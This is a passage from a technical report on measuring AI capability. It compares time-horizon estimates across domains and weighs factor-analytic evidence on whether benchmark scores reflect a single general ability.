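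Some benchmarks had results for single tasks, or for groups of easy, medium and hard tasks, which was enough to fit both a horizon and a slope. Most benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, which can't determine two unknowns. For those, the analysis assumed a slope of 0.6, the average in METR's own suite, and solved for the horizon that would produce the observed score.

The assumed slope matters most when a score is far from 50%. Suppose an AI scores 85% on a benchmark whose tasks all take people ten minutes:

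| Slope | Change in the odds of success per doubling of length | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | divided by 3.3 | 27 minutes |
| 0.6 | divided by 1.8 | 74 minutes |
| 0.25 | divided by 1.28 | about 20 hours |

On METR's own tasks, the shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method's result. It was less accurate on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems where the true slope is much steeper than 0.6, and greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini there.

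METR also set a rule for when a horizon is meaningful. Its main analysis excludes any benchmark on which more than half of the AIs have a slope below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, an AI with a one-hour horizon would still complete 27% of 16-hour tasks, compared with 8% at a slope of 0.6.

### Similar growth from very different levels

In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best AIs of early 2025 had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these were doubling every two to six months. METR's own suite was in the middle of this group. Horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website or a spreadsheet, were 40 to 100 times shorter, or about two years behind, but were growing at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

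The human times behind these figures are rough. Kwa timed himself on 28 problems from the MATH benchmark. For LiveCodeBench, he used 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on his memory of preparing for job interviews. Errors of a factor of two or three are plausible, so the close agreement among the intellectual domains could be partly luck. But errors of that size can't explain a 40- to 100-fold difference.

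An AI with a 100-minute horizon in software would have had a horizon of only 1 to 2.5 minutes in computer use. Scholl's objection predicts this kind of difference. Poor mouse control may explain part of it. The OSWorld paper examined 550 failures and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the AI had planned the right steps. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where AIs can read a web page's structure as text, so clicking is probably not the whole explanation.

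The Tesla result provides little evidence about whether AI has one underlying ability, because the car's software is a different system from the language models in the other domains. METR estimated Tesla's horizon from the distance driven between driver takeovers, as recorded on a website that collects owners' data. Waymo's cars are probably far ahead of Tesla's, but Waymo doesn't publish the figures needed to estimate their horizon.

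All these values date from 2025, and horizons on METR's suite have since risen from under two hours to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. There is no equally broad update for the computer-use gap, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* still cited the factor of 40 to 100 in November 2026. Physical work seems to lag further. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. At the other extreme, chess engines plausibly have horizons of years.

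Newer estimates for cybersecurity show how much a time horizon depends on how researchers measure it. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025) estimated a horizon of six minutes for the best models, doubling about every five months. A 2026 study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested the method with ten security professionals. It found horizons of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The second estimate is thirty times the first, but doubling every five months gives only about a fivefold increase in a year.

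Much of the difference probably comes from who set the human times. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, the source of the 2025 estimate, relied heavily on the fastest team's time in hacking competitions and accepts that this could be a major reason for the short horizons. Computing budgets also matter. Lyptus allowed two million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, for each attempt. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute's own cap of 2.5 million tokens artificially lowers success rates, and that models given up to 100 million tokens on a larger cyber test would probably have improved further with more. On its original suite, METR gave models enough computing power for their performance to level off. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizons of three hours in cybersecurity and twelve hours on METR's suite could therefore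 reflect the same underlying ability.

### Video length and freelance prices

Some benchmarks failed METR's test because their longer tasks were barely harder than their shorter ones. On Video-MME, where AIs answer questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, although the benchmark has none longer than an hour. On LongVideoBench, models usually scored lower on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 to 60 seconds.

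Long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage, which might have hidden an effect of length. To check, Kwa and Cheng ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which marks the footage needed to answer each question. Each doubling of the relevant footage changed the success rate by −0.9 percentage points (95% interval −2.1 to +0.3), so length still had little or no effect.

In their explanation, as in Ord's half-life model, a long task is a chain of steps that must all succeed, so length makes a task harder only when it adds steps. A question about an hour-long video may require looking at two scenes, the same number as a question about a short clip.

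This explanation fits the results, but Zhao showed that we can't infer from horizon curves how the risk of failure builds up within a task. Results from competitive programming also suggest that something besides the number of steps matters. LiveCodeBench's slope would match that of METR's suite only if hard problems took people about 40 times as long as easy ones, rather than the five times that Kwa assumed. METR suspects that the hard problems are harder in ways other than length.

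The video results are not direct evidence against using human time to predict success, because a video's length can differ from the time a person needs to answer a question about it. A person can skip to the end, search for a scene or watch at double speed. Kwa and Cheng could not find human times for these questions, and they acknowledge that human times might predict success better than video length does.

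The price of a freelance job is also only a substitute for human time. A client may pay more for urgent work or a rare skill, or may misjudge how long the job will take. Price did not predict success on SWE-Lancer, which surprised Kwa and Cheng because the jobs require much the same skills as METR's tasks. The reason could be that price is a poor measure of the hours a freelance job takes, or that those hours are a poor measure of its difficulty. Only timing people on the jobs would show which explanation is right.

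### Human time and success in ordinary jobs

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues tested the link on a much wider range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). They had GPT-4 select tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs, on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to complete it. The researchers collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models, the newest from August 2025.

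People with at least six months' experience in the occupation judged the answers without knowing that AI had written them. They rated five answers to each example from 1 to 9, where 7 or higher meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. In total, they gave 60,845 ratings on 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. They also estimated how long each task would take a person. The median was 2.75 hours, and a tenth of the tasks had estimates of 25 hours or more.

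The raters accepted 60% of the answers. A task ten times as long had log-odds of acceptance only 0.27 lower, a drop of 6.6 percentage points from that average. The slope is about 0.08 per doubling of length, a third of METR's cut-off. Human time barely predicted whether a rater would accept a particular answer, with a pseudo-R² of about 0.005, where 0 means no predictive value.

Average results can follow a smooth trend with task length even when length barely predicts individual results. When Mertens and colleagues sorted the tasks into ten groups by length, length explained 91% of the variation in the groups' average acceptance rates. With 100 narrower groups, some of them empty, it explained 37%.

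The slopes also varied among the 22 groups of occupations:

| Occupations | Answers accepted | Change in log-odds for a tenfold longer task |
|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | −0.39 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | −0.29 |
| Management | 56.0% | −0.28 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | −0.14 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Legal | 49.8% | +0.07 (not significant) |

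In half the groups, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Legal tasks had the lowest acceptance rate, but that rate had no clear relation to task length, so something other than length made them hard.

Growth in horizons also means little when the slope is this shallow. For the leading models, Mertens and colleagues found that the log-odds of acceptance rose by 0.41 a year and fell by 0.31 for each tenfold increase in task length. A year's progress therefore offset a 21-fold increase in length, so the horizon doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's data. If the curve had the slope they estimated from METR's data (1.08 per tenfold increase), the same yearly improvement would have doubled the horizon every nine or ten months. The shallow curve also makes the 50% horizon about 30,000 times the 80% horizon, compared with four to six times in METR's suite. The researchers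 prefer to report acceptance rates, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

### Why the slope is so much shallower than METR's

Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for their flatter curve. Their data have few of the very short tasks that METR includes, but removing METR's shortest tasks only reduced its slope from 1.08 to 0.99. Pooling 41 models could flatten the curve, but the curves for single models were mostly no steeper. Random errors in the raters' estimates of human time would also flatten it, but in a simulation the typical error had to reach a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. They think the most likely explanation is that METR's tasks have definite right answers and theirs often don't.

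Computer and mathematical occupations had almost the same slope as the whole sample, so the subject of the work can't be the main reason. The main reason could be the format of the tasks. A job that takes 20 hours usually involves files, colleagues and discoveries along the way, but this study reduced it to a 150-word description and an answer of at most 700 words. The rater may have given the time for the full job, while the AI only had to write a page about it. If longer jobs are harder because they have more steps, this design removes many of those steps.

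Some acceptances and rejections may also have been unrelated to quality, which would weaken any link between quality and task length. Nearly every answer had a single rater, so the study can't show how often two experienced workers would disagree. The study is good evidence that human time predicts little about whether people accept short written answers to work problems, but weaker evidence about whether an AI could carry out the work from start to finish.

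### Inferring human time from AI results

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, work in the opposite direction, using AI results to estimate how long tasks take people. They combined METR's tasks with four other benchmarks:

- SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software fixes
- MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions
- Cybench, a set of hacking challenges
- GDPval, which covers professional work in 44 occupations

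Liu and colleagues used an item response model that gave each task a latent difficulty and a slope, and each AI a single ability. On METR's tasks, they fitted a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. The line explained 81% of the variation, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. They could then use the line to convert the difficulty of any other task into minutes of human time without timing anyone.

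If hours are a common unit, these estimates should match real human times in new domains. On Cybench, 92.3% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the times recorded in competitions, and they explained 45% of the variation in those times. Liu and colleagues left out challenges that no AI model had solved, because their difficulty can't be estimated reliably. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates matched engineers' rough time categories better than direct guesses by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did.

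Both checks use software or cybersecurity tasks, which METR's suite already covers. GDPval would be a harder test, but Liu and colleagues had no exact human times for it. Their method estimates that most GDPval tasks take roughly 4 to 15 minutes. That looks short, since professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks to reflect real work.

The benchmarks also have few AIs in common. None of the AIs with results on METR's tasks had results on GDPval or MLE-bench. Six also had results on SWE-bench Verified, and other AIs had results on both SWE-bench and GDPval. The conversion from GDPval scores to METR's minutes therefore relies on the assumption that one ability governs both software fixes and office work, which a test of coherence would need to establish. Liu and colleagues showed that their estimates barely changed when they deleted up to 70% of the results at random.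 But this doesn't test how the estimates would change if the missing combinations followed a different pattern.

The computer-use gap shows how the conversion could go wrong. Suppose an AI has a 100-minute horizon in software and completes half of the computer-use tasks that take people two minutes. This method would count those two-minute tasks as 100-minute tasks, because the AI succeeds at them as often as at 100-minute software tasks. The estimates would hide any difference in time horizon between domains, and no one would notice without timing people.

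The straight line is also doubtful within software, because the estimates for SWE-bench Verified cluster around 4 to 15 minutes, inside the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found.

Liu and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every six months, and they describe this as an independent reproduction of METR's trend. It is partly independent because the newest AIs in their data never attempted METR's tasks. But their task times in minutes come from METR, and their argument for a straight line starts from METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially.

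The slopes differ greatly between benchmarks. One extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 50 at METR's typical slope of 3.92, but only by 3 at GDPval's 1.10. Professional work again has the shallower slope and scores that depend on judgement. Gemini 3 Pro graded the GDPval answers without seeing an expert's version, so noisy grading may explain some of the difference.

### Domains missing from the comparison

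METR had a good reason to leave out benchmarks with shallow slopes, since the horizon for video would have been extrapolated far beyond the length of any video in the test. But the rule also affects what the survey can show, because it keeps only the benchmarks where length matters. If METR had applied it to the 22 groups of occupations in Mertens and colleagues' data, none would have passed, since even the steepest slope, for personal care, is only about 0.12 per doubling, and the survey's summary of the remaining domains would not have changed.

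Under the rule, METR also accepted some benchmarks without a test. It had no results on individual tasks for OSWorld and WebArena, so it assumed a slope of 0.6 instead of measuring it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate clearly fell as the time humans needed increased, but the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro's hardly fell at all. METR left out results like Gemini's, so the published trend omits some of the strongest models on that benchmark.

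Benchmark builders prefer tasks that are cheap to run and score, which are also the easiest to train on, and they may choose fields where they expect progress soon. METR acknowledges that both tendencies could make its sample unrepresentative, and that it has too few domains with short horizons to tell whether those domains tend to catch up or stagnate. It adds that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, management and nursing, require skills mostly missing from its benchmarks.

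## Do benchmark scores share a single dimension?

If AI systems differ mainly in one ability, that should be visible in benchmark scores alone, without timing anyone. Researchers check how closely scores on different tests rise and fall together across many models, and how many numbers per model they need to reproduce the pattern. Psychologists developed these methods to study human intelligence and have disagreed for over a century about what the results mean.

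### From correlations to factors

The data form a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The correlation between two tests shows how closely their columns move together. It is 1 if one score rises in a straight line with the other, 0 if there is no such relation, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. A correlation matrix lists the values for every pair of tests, as in this invented example:

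| | Mathematics | Coding | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Coding | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Reading | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) puts all the tests on the same scale and finds the weighted total of the scores that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. The second component is the weighted total that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In the example, the first component accounts for 76% of the variance, the usual measure of spread. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the first component would account for a third even if the three tests were unrelated.

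Factor analysis instead assumes that something unobserved lies behind the scores:

score on a test = loading × factor + a part specific to that test

The factor has one value for each model, and a test's loading is how strongly its scores depend on the factor. If a single factor is enough to explain the correlations, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for reading reproduce the correlation matrix exactly (for example, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variance that comes from the factor. The shares here are 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average. PCA gave 76% for the same data because its components also capture some of the variance specific to each test, including measurement error.

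Researchers can't tell from three tests whether one factor is enough, because some set of three loadings nearly always fits three positive correlations. Twelve tests have 66 correlations but only 12 loadings, so a one-factor model can fit them badly. Researchers judge the fit with statistics such as the Tucker–Lewis index (TLI), which should be about 0.95 or higher. If one factor fits badly, they can add more.

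Researchers use several rules to decide how many factors to keep. Most rules use eigenvalues, which give the variance of each component in units of one test, so a component with an eigenvalue of 2 holds as much variance as two tests. Under Kaiser's rule, researchers keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1. In parallel analysis, they generate random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keep only the components with larger eigenvalues than the random scores produced. In the Hull method, they compare solutions with different numbers of factors and choose the one that best balances fit and simplicity.

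### Studies of models up to early 2024

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They used the Hull method to choose the number of factors and kept three, which they named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text) and reasoning. They concluded that the capabilities of language models are not monolithic.

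The study's best evidence against a single dimension is that some models ranked in one order on language modelling and the opposite order on reasoning, which a single number can't represent. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, scored higher than the best version of OpenAI's InstructGPT on the language-modelling factor (1.06 to 0.47) but far lower on reasoning (−0.01 to 3.58). More generally, models with extra training in following instructions tended to do better on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on language modelling (−0.50).

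However, 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted poorly, with a TLI of 0.61. A second method, better suited to small samples, also found three factors, but it used the same data. The factor names are a matter of judgement. Tests of social bias and of common misconceptions depended on the "reasoning" factor about as strongly as school mathematics did.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. The correlations between test scores were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people's scores on different mental tests. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

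One factor alone did not fit the data, despite this apparently strong support for a single dimension. Parallel analysis pointed to one factor, but the one-factor model had a Tucker-Lewis index of only 0.81. Ilić and Gignac's planned model, with four separate abilities, failed because it implied negative variances. The model that fit combined the general factor with a narrower one for knowledge and reading, and allowed three pairs of tests to be related directly. They added these features after simpler models failed, so the final structure needs checking on new data.

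The comparison with people is also less striking than it looks. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and none tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac accept that this narrow range may have inflated their general factor. Longer tests also measure more precisely, which raises the correlations between them. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63, which is still higher than in people.

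### One factor, five factors and eight

More recent studies disagree about the number of factors. The clearest result for a single dimension comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), which analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

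Haznitrama and colleagues take this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. In a separate experiment, they gave ten models a visual puzzle that involves picking the missing piece of a pattern. Their scores were almost uncorrelated with their averages on standard benchmarks (0.09). The general factor might therefore miss something that matters for visual reasoning, but ten models are too few to be confident. The standard formula gives a 95% interval of about −0.57 to 0.68 for the correlation.

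*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used the largest sample, 4,395 models with publicly available parameters. The tests were 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. Correlations between pairs of tests averaged 0.64 but ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. Parallel analysis kept five factors, and the largest accounted for 72% of the variance the five jointly explained.

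That 72% leaves out the variance specific to each test, so it is not comparable with the 75% in the previous study. If the five factors together explained 80% of the total variance, for example, the largest would account for about 58% of the total.

At the other extreme, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (*From Benchmarks to Skills*, 2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They labelled the factors as skills, such as understanding long documents, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. Two models with nearly equal ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, had quite different profiles across the eight factors.

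| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for keeping factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then fit | One general and one narrower factor |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | Five factors, one dominant |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and a threshold of 85% of variance | Eight factors |

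### Why the counts differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the methods. Kaiser's rule keeps components with eigenvalues above 1. An eigenvalue of 1 represents 10% of the variance when there are 10 tests but only 2.3% when there are 44, so the rule can keep much smaller dimensions in a large set of tests. It also does little to exclude components that arise by chance when there are few models relative to the number of tests. If the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks were completely random, about 18 components would have eigenvalues above 1. Maimon and colleagues describe their choice of eight dimensions as a compromise between statistical support and ease of interpretation, and don't claim it is the one correct number.

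The number of factors also depends on which tests are included. If a set of benchmarks contains only one vision test, factor analysis treats whatever is special about vision as specific to that test. With ten vision tests, the same differences between models could form a factor. Four of the tasks used by Burnell and colleagues mainly tested language modelling, which was enough to produce a language-modelling factor. Finding one factor in a set of tests therefore doesn't rule out other abilities that the set barely covers.

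Researchers also choose how to divide the common variance between factors. A map can describe positions by distance north and east, or just as well by distance north-east and north-west. Factors can be rotated in the same way, and every rotation reproduces the correlations equally well. Some rotations gather most of what the tests share into one general factor, while others spread it over several. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which held 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. These factors were correlated with each other, at 0.22 to 0.51, so there could still be a general factor above them. Maimon and colleagues treated their eight factors as uncorrelated, so their analysis could not have shown a general factor above them.

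A single ability can even look like several factors if some tests are much harder than others. Suppose four models of steadily rising ability take an easy test and a hard one, and both tests follow the ECI's formula with the same slope:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Hard test | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% |

The same ability determines both rows, but their correlation is only 0.59, because the easy test separates the weaker models and the hard test separates the stronger ones. Converting the percentages to log-odds raises the correlation to 1. Factor analysis of raw percentages can therefore group tests by difficulty instead of by skill. This may have happened in Maimon and colleagues' data, where a test on paraphrases of news sentences shared a factor with a test on legal contracts. They suggest that the tests' shared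 simplicity outweighed their difference in subject.

### A general factor without a common skill

A large first component shows that scores rise together across the models in the sample. It doesn't show that the tests use a common skill. To see why, suppose that two new models appear each year, one built for coding and the other for vision. In year t, the coding model scores 20t + 5 on coding and 20t − 5 on vision, and the vision model has the reverse:

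| Year | Coding model: coding / vision | Vision model: coding / vision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 / 15 | 15 / 25 |
| 2 | 45 / 35 | 35 / 45 |
| 3 | 65 / 55 | 55 / 65 |
| 4 | 85 / 75 | 75 / 85 |

Across all eight models, coding and vision scores have a correlation of 0.90, and the first principal component explains 95% of the variance. But within each year the correlation is −1, because the model that is better at coding is always worse at vision. The scores rise together only because developers improve both skills every year.

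In this example, the first component tracks AI progress well, but it can't help choose between two models from the same year because they score the same on it. Its share of the variance also depends on the range of models sampled. With only years 3 and 4, the correlation falls to 0.60 and the first component's share falls to 80%. Rotation also changes how the variance is divided. "Coding" and "vision" describe the eight models just as fully as "overall level" and "coding minus vision", but each of the two skills accounts for exactly half the variance.

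Studies of AI models usually mix small and large systems, and often old and new ones, so scores on unrelated skills can rise together. Psychologists who study intelligence usually avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age.

### What remains after removing model size

Kearns tried to make a comparable correction for the size of AI models, measured by their number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). For each test in BIG-Bench Hard, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its size, then measured how far each model scored above or below the prediction. Correlating these differences between tests, rather than the original scores, reduced the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 and the largest eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34. A few pairs of tests became slightly negatively correlated.

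Removing the year from the two-skill example leaves a correlation of −1, but removing size from the real scores left a clearly positive one. Among models of the same size, those that did well on one puzzle still tended to do well on the others.

Kearns concludes instead that the general factor is an illusion created by model size, and that this also best explains the factor Ilić and Gignac found. Part of the evidence is that size explained 47% of the variation in the largest factor. Kearns also fitted a statistical model that adjusts for size and uses log-odds, corrected for guessing, instead of raw percentages. The factor that had accounted for 72% of the shared variance disappeared, and the three largest factors now accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

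The factor split even when Kearns used log-odds without taking size into account. The three largest shares were then 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same as when size was included. The split is evidence against a single ability, since log-odds should make tests that depend on one ability more strongly correlated, as they did in the example of the easy and hard tests. But the evidence is weak, because the conversion exaggerates small errors in scores near the level of guessing, and because the shares depend on rotation.

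Size is also only a rough measure of what developers put into a model. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data, and a newer one usually benefits from better methods. These differences could explain some of the remaining correlation of 0.48. If size helps make a model capable, though, removing its effect also removes some real capability. The correction shows that size explains part of why scores rise together, but it can't show whether the rest comes from one ability.

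### What the ECI leaves out

Ho and colleagues never claimed that one number fully describes a model. They compared the scores that the ECI's formula predicts with the models' actual scores. The predictions were fairly good on benchmarks with plenty of data (more than 40 scores), where they explained an average of 81% of the variation.

Some prediction errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic's models are more heavily optimised for code, and Google's for tasks that involve images.

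Greg Burnham, also at Epoch AI, found a similar pattern with PCA. The first component of the benchmark scores reflected general capability. He called the second "Claudiness" because Claude models scored high on it. They were relatively good at using tools over many steps and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

This is much like the two-skill example, with a large component for overall progress and a smaller one for specialisation. The smaller component matters most to someone comparing the best models of the day, because their overall levels are close together. It may be less stable than the abilities psychologists find in people, because it partly reflects what each company chooses to train its models to do. If Anthropic put more effort into vision, the smaller component could weaken or change its meaning.

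### Common cause or overlapping abilities

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that mental tests correlate positively because they all draw on a general intelligence. People who read a general factor as a measure of one quantity usually have a common cause of this kind in mind.

Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, showed in 1916 that the same correlations can arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has a thousand small, independent abilities, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests correlate because their selections overlap. If one test uses a fraction p of the abilities and another uses a fraction q, both use about pq of them, and the expected correlation between the tests is pq / √(pq) = √(pq).

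For example, suppose mathematics uses 81% of the abilities, coding 64% and reading 49%. The expected correlations are 0.72 between mathematics and coding, 0.63 between mathematics and reading, and 0.56 between coding and reading. These match the matrix at the start of this section. A single factor also reproduced that matrix perfectly, so no further analysis of it could show which explanation is right.

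Thomson's account seems plausible for AI. A question about a contract may require a model to understand English, find the relevant clause, do some arithmetic and give its answer in the right format. Other tests need many of the same abilities. Sourbut's explanation of time horizons similarly treats a task as a collection of requirements. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor represents intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has learned in training. A model trained on more of everything would have more of Thomson's small abilities, and would do better on most tests without having more of any single ability.

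A third explanation is mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006. In their model, abilities start out unrelated but become correlated during development because growth in one aids growth in others. A child who reads well, for example, finds it easier to learn history. In AI, training on code might improve a model's reasoning in other subjects, which would help it learn more from other text.

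Developers could test these explanations by training two otherwise identical models, giving one of them extra training in a single skill, and seeing which other scores change. If the extra training strengthens a common cause, scores should rise on all tests, and rise most on those with high loadings. On Thomson's account, scores should rise only on tests that use that skill. Under mutualism, the benefit should spread gradually as training continues. Comparisons of released models are much weaker evidence, because companies change many things at once. For instance, instruction training is related in opposite directions to reasoning and language modelling, but this finding comes from comparing different models, so other differences between them might explain it.

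The explanations also differ in what a general score would mean. If there is a common cause, the score estimates how much of it a model has. On Thomson's account, the score estimates how many abilities a model has, much as a vocabulary test estimates how many words a person knows. Two people who know the same number of words may know different ones, so which of them does better depends on the words in the test. But someone who knows 40,000 words will do better than someone who knows 5,000 on almost any vocabulary test. Similarly, a general score could be reliable for comparing models several years apart but a poor guide to small differences between the current leaders.

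### Measured quantities and constructed indexes

A number can be useful without measuring a single underlying quantity. A consumer price index combines the prices of things such as bread, rent and transport. Statisticians don't assume that a hidden quantity causes all of these prices, and the index still works if rents rise while food gets cheaper. They choose the items and weights to match what households buy, and changing the items or weights would change what the index means.

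A thermometer differs from a price index because temperature causes its reading. If two thermometers in the same place disagree, at least one is wrong, whereas two price indexes can disagree without either being wrong, for instance if one describes pensioners' spending and the other students'.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built an index of this second kind in 2025, when they proposed a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They divided human cognition into ten broad abilities, including mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory, and gave each a weight of 10%. The total shows how close an AI comes to the abilities of a well-educated adult. It can be meaningful even if the ten scores aren't correlated. But Hendrycks and colleagues need to justify the list and the equal weights, and factor analysis can't do that. It could show that two abilities nearly always go together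 in current models, but not how much either should count.

In the two-skill example, equal weights for coding and vision give both models in year t a score of 20t. If coding counts for 80%, the coding model scores 20t + 3 and the vision model 20t − 3. If vision counts for 80%, the vision model leads. All these indexes rise by 20 points a year because both skills improve at the same rate, so the weights affect which model is ahead but not the trend. If coding improved by 30 points a year and vision by 10, the index could rise by anything from 10 to 30 points a year, depending on the weights.

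The ECI's formula treats capability as a quantity that causes the scores, as temperature causes a thermometer's reading. If no such quantity exists, the ECI can still serve as an index, but its weights need a separate justification. They depend on which benchmarks people have built, how many models have taken each one and how steep the fitted curves are, not on how much each skill matters to anyone. Separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, like the ones Lee reported, avoid part of this problem because readers can weight each subject to suit their purpose.

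## Does the scale keep its meaning as models and tests change?

An index with fixed weights combines the same skills in the same proportions every year. Measures of AI progress rarely have that advantage, because benchmarks saturate and their replacements may test different skills.

Suppose model A scores 70% on coding and 30% on vision, and model B scores the reverse. On a test that is half coding and half vision, both score 50%. If the test's makers then change the mix to 80% coding, A scores 62% and B scores 38%, although neither model has changed.

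A changing mix can also make steady progress look faster. Suppose the best model starts at 40% on both skills and gains 10 points a year in coding and 2 in vision:

| Year | Coding | Vision | Even mix throughout | 80% coding from year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 42% | 46% | 46% |
| 2 | 60% | 44% | 52% | 56.8% |
| 3 | 70% | 46% | 58% | 65.2% |

With the even mix, the total rises by 6 points every year. When the mix changes, the total jumps by 10.8 points and then rises by 8.4, although neither skill is improving any faster.

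### Testing whether items favour one group of models

A scale has measurement invariance if a score means the same thing across different groups of models, sets of tasks and dates. In the ECI's formula, this requires each benchmark to have the same difficulty and slope for every group. Psychologists call it differential item functioning (DIF) when an item is harder for one group than for another of equal ability.

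To test an item for DIF, researchers estimate each model's ability from the other items, match models of similar ability from the two groups, and compare their success on the item. Suppose that, at equal ability, Claude models complete a coding task 60% of the time and Gemini models 40%. Their odds of success are 1.5 and 0.67, so the task is about 0.8 log-odds units easier for the Claude models. If this log-odds gap is the same at every level of ability, only the item's difficulty differs between the groups. If the gap changes with ability, the slope differs too.

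Researchers can run a similar check with factor analysis. They fit the same factors to both groups, force each test's loading to be equal across the groups, and see whether the fit gets much worse. They then do the same for each test's baseline, which is the score expected at a given level of the factor. Comparing models from different groups requires equal loadings and equal baselines.

Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the ECI's formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images. These prediction errors are an informal sign of DIF between model families. DIF is always relative, so the same results could mean that the coding test favours Claude or that the image test favours Gemini, and researchers have to decide which items to treat as neutral. DIF in school exams often suggests an unfair question, but an AI's advantage in coding may be real, and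 a single score cannot represent it.

When models are grouped by release period, the main obstacle is missing data. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks and could fill only 42% of the table. Many newer benchmarks did not exist when the early models came out, and developers often stop reporting older ones. Even when a benchmark has scores for both older and newer models, one group may be near the lowest or highest possible score.

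### A general factor that may have weakened

Krakauer asked whether the general factor changed between 2019 and 2025. He used four benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programs). For each release period, he calculated how much of the variance the first principal component explained.

| Release period | Models | Share of the first component |
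|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers used much the same method until early 2024, training larger models on more data, and then began to specialise. The last period includes the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering.

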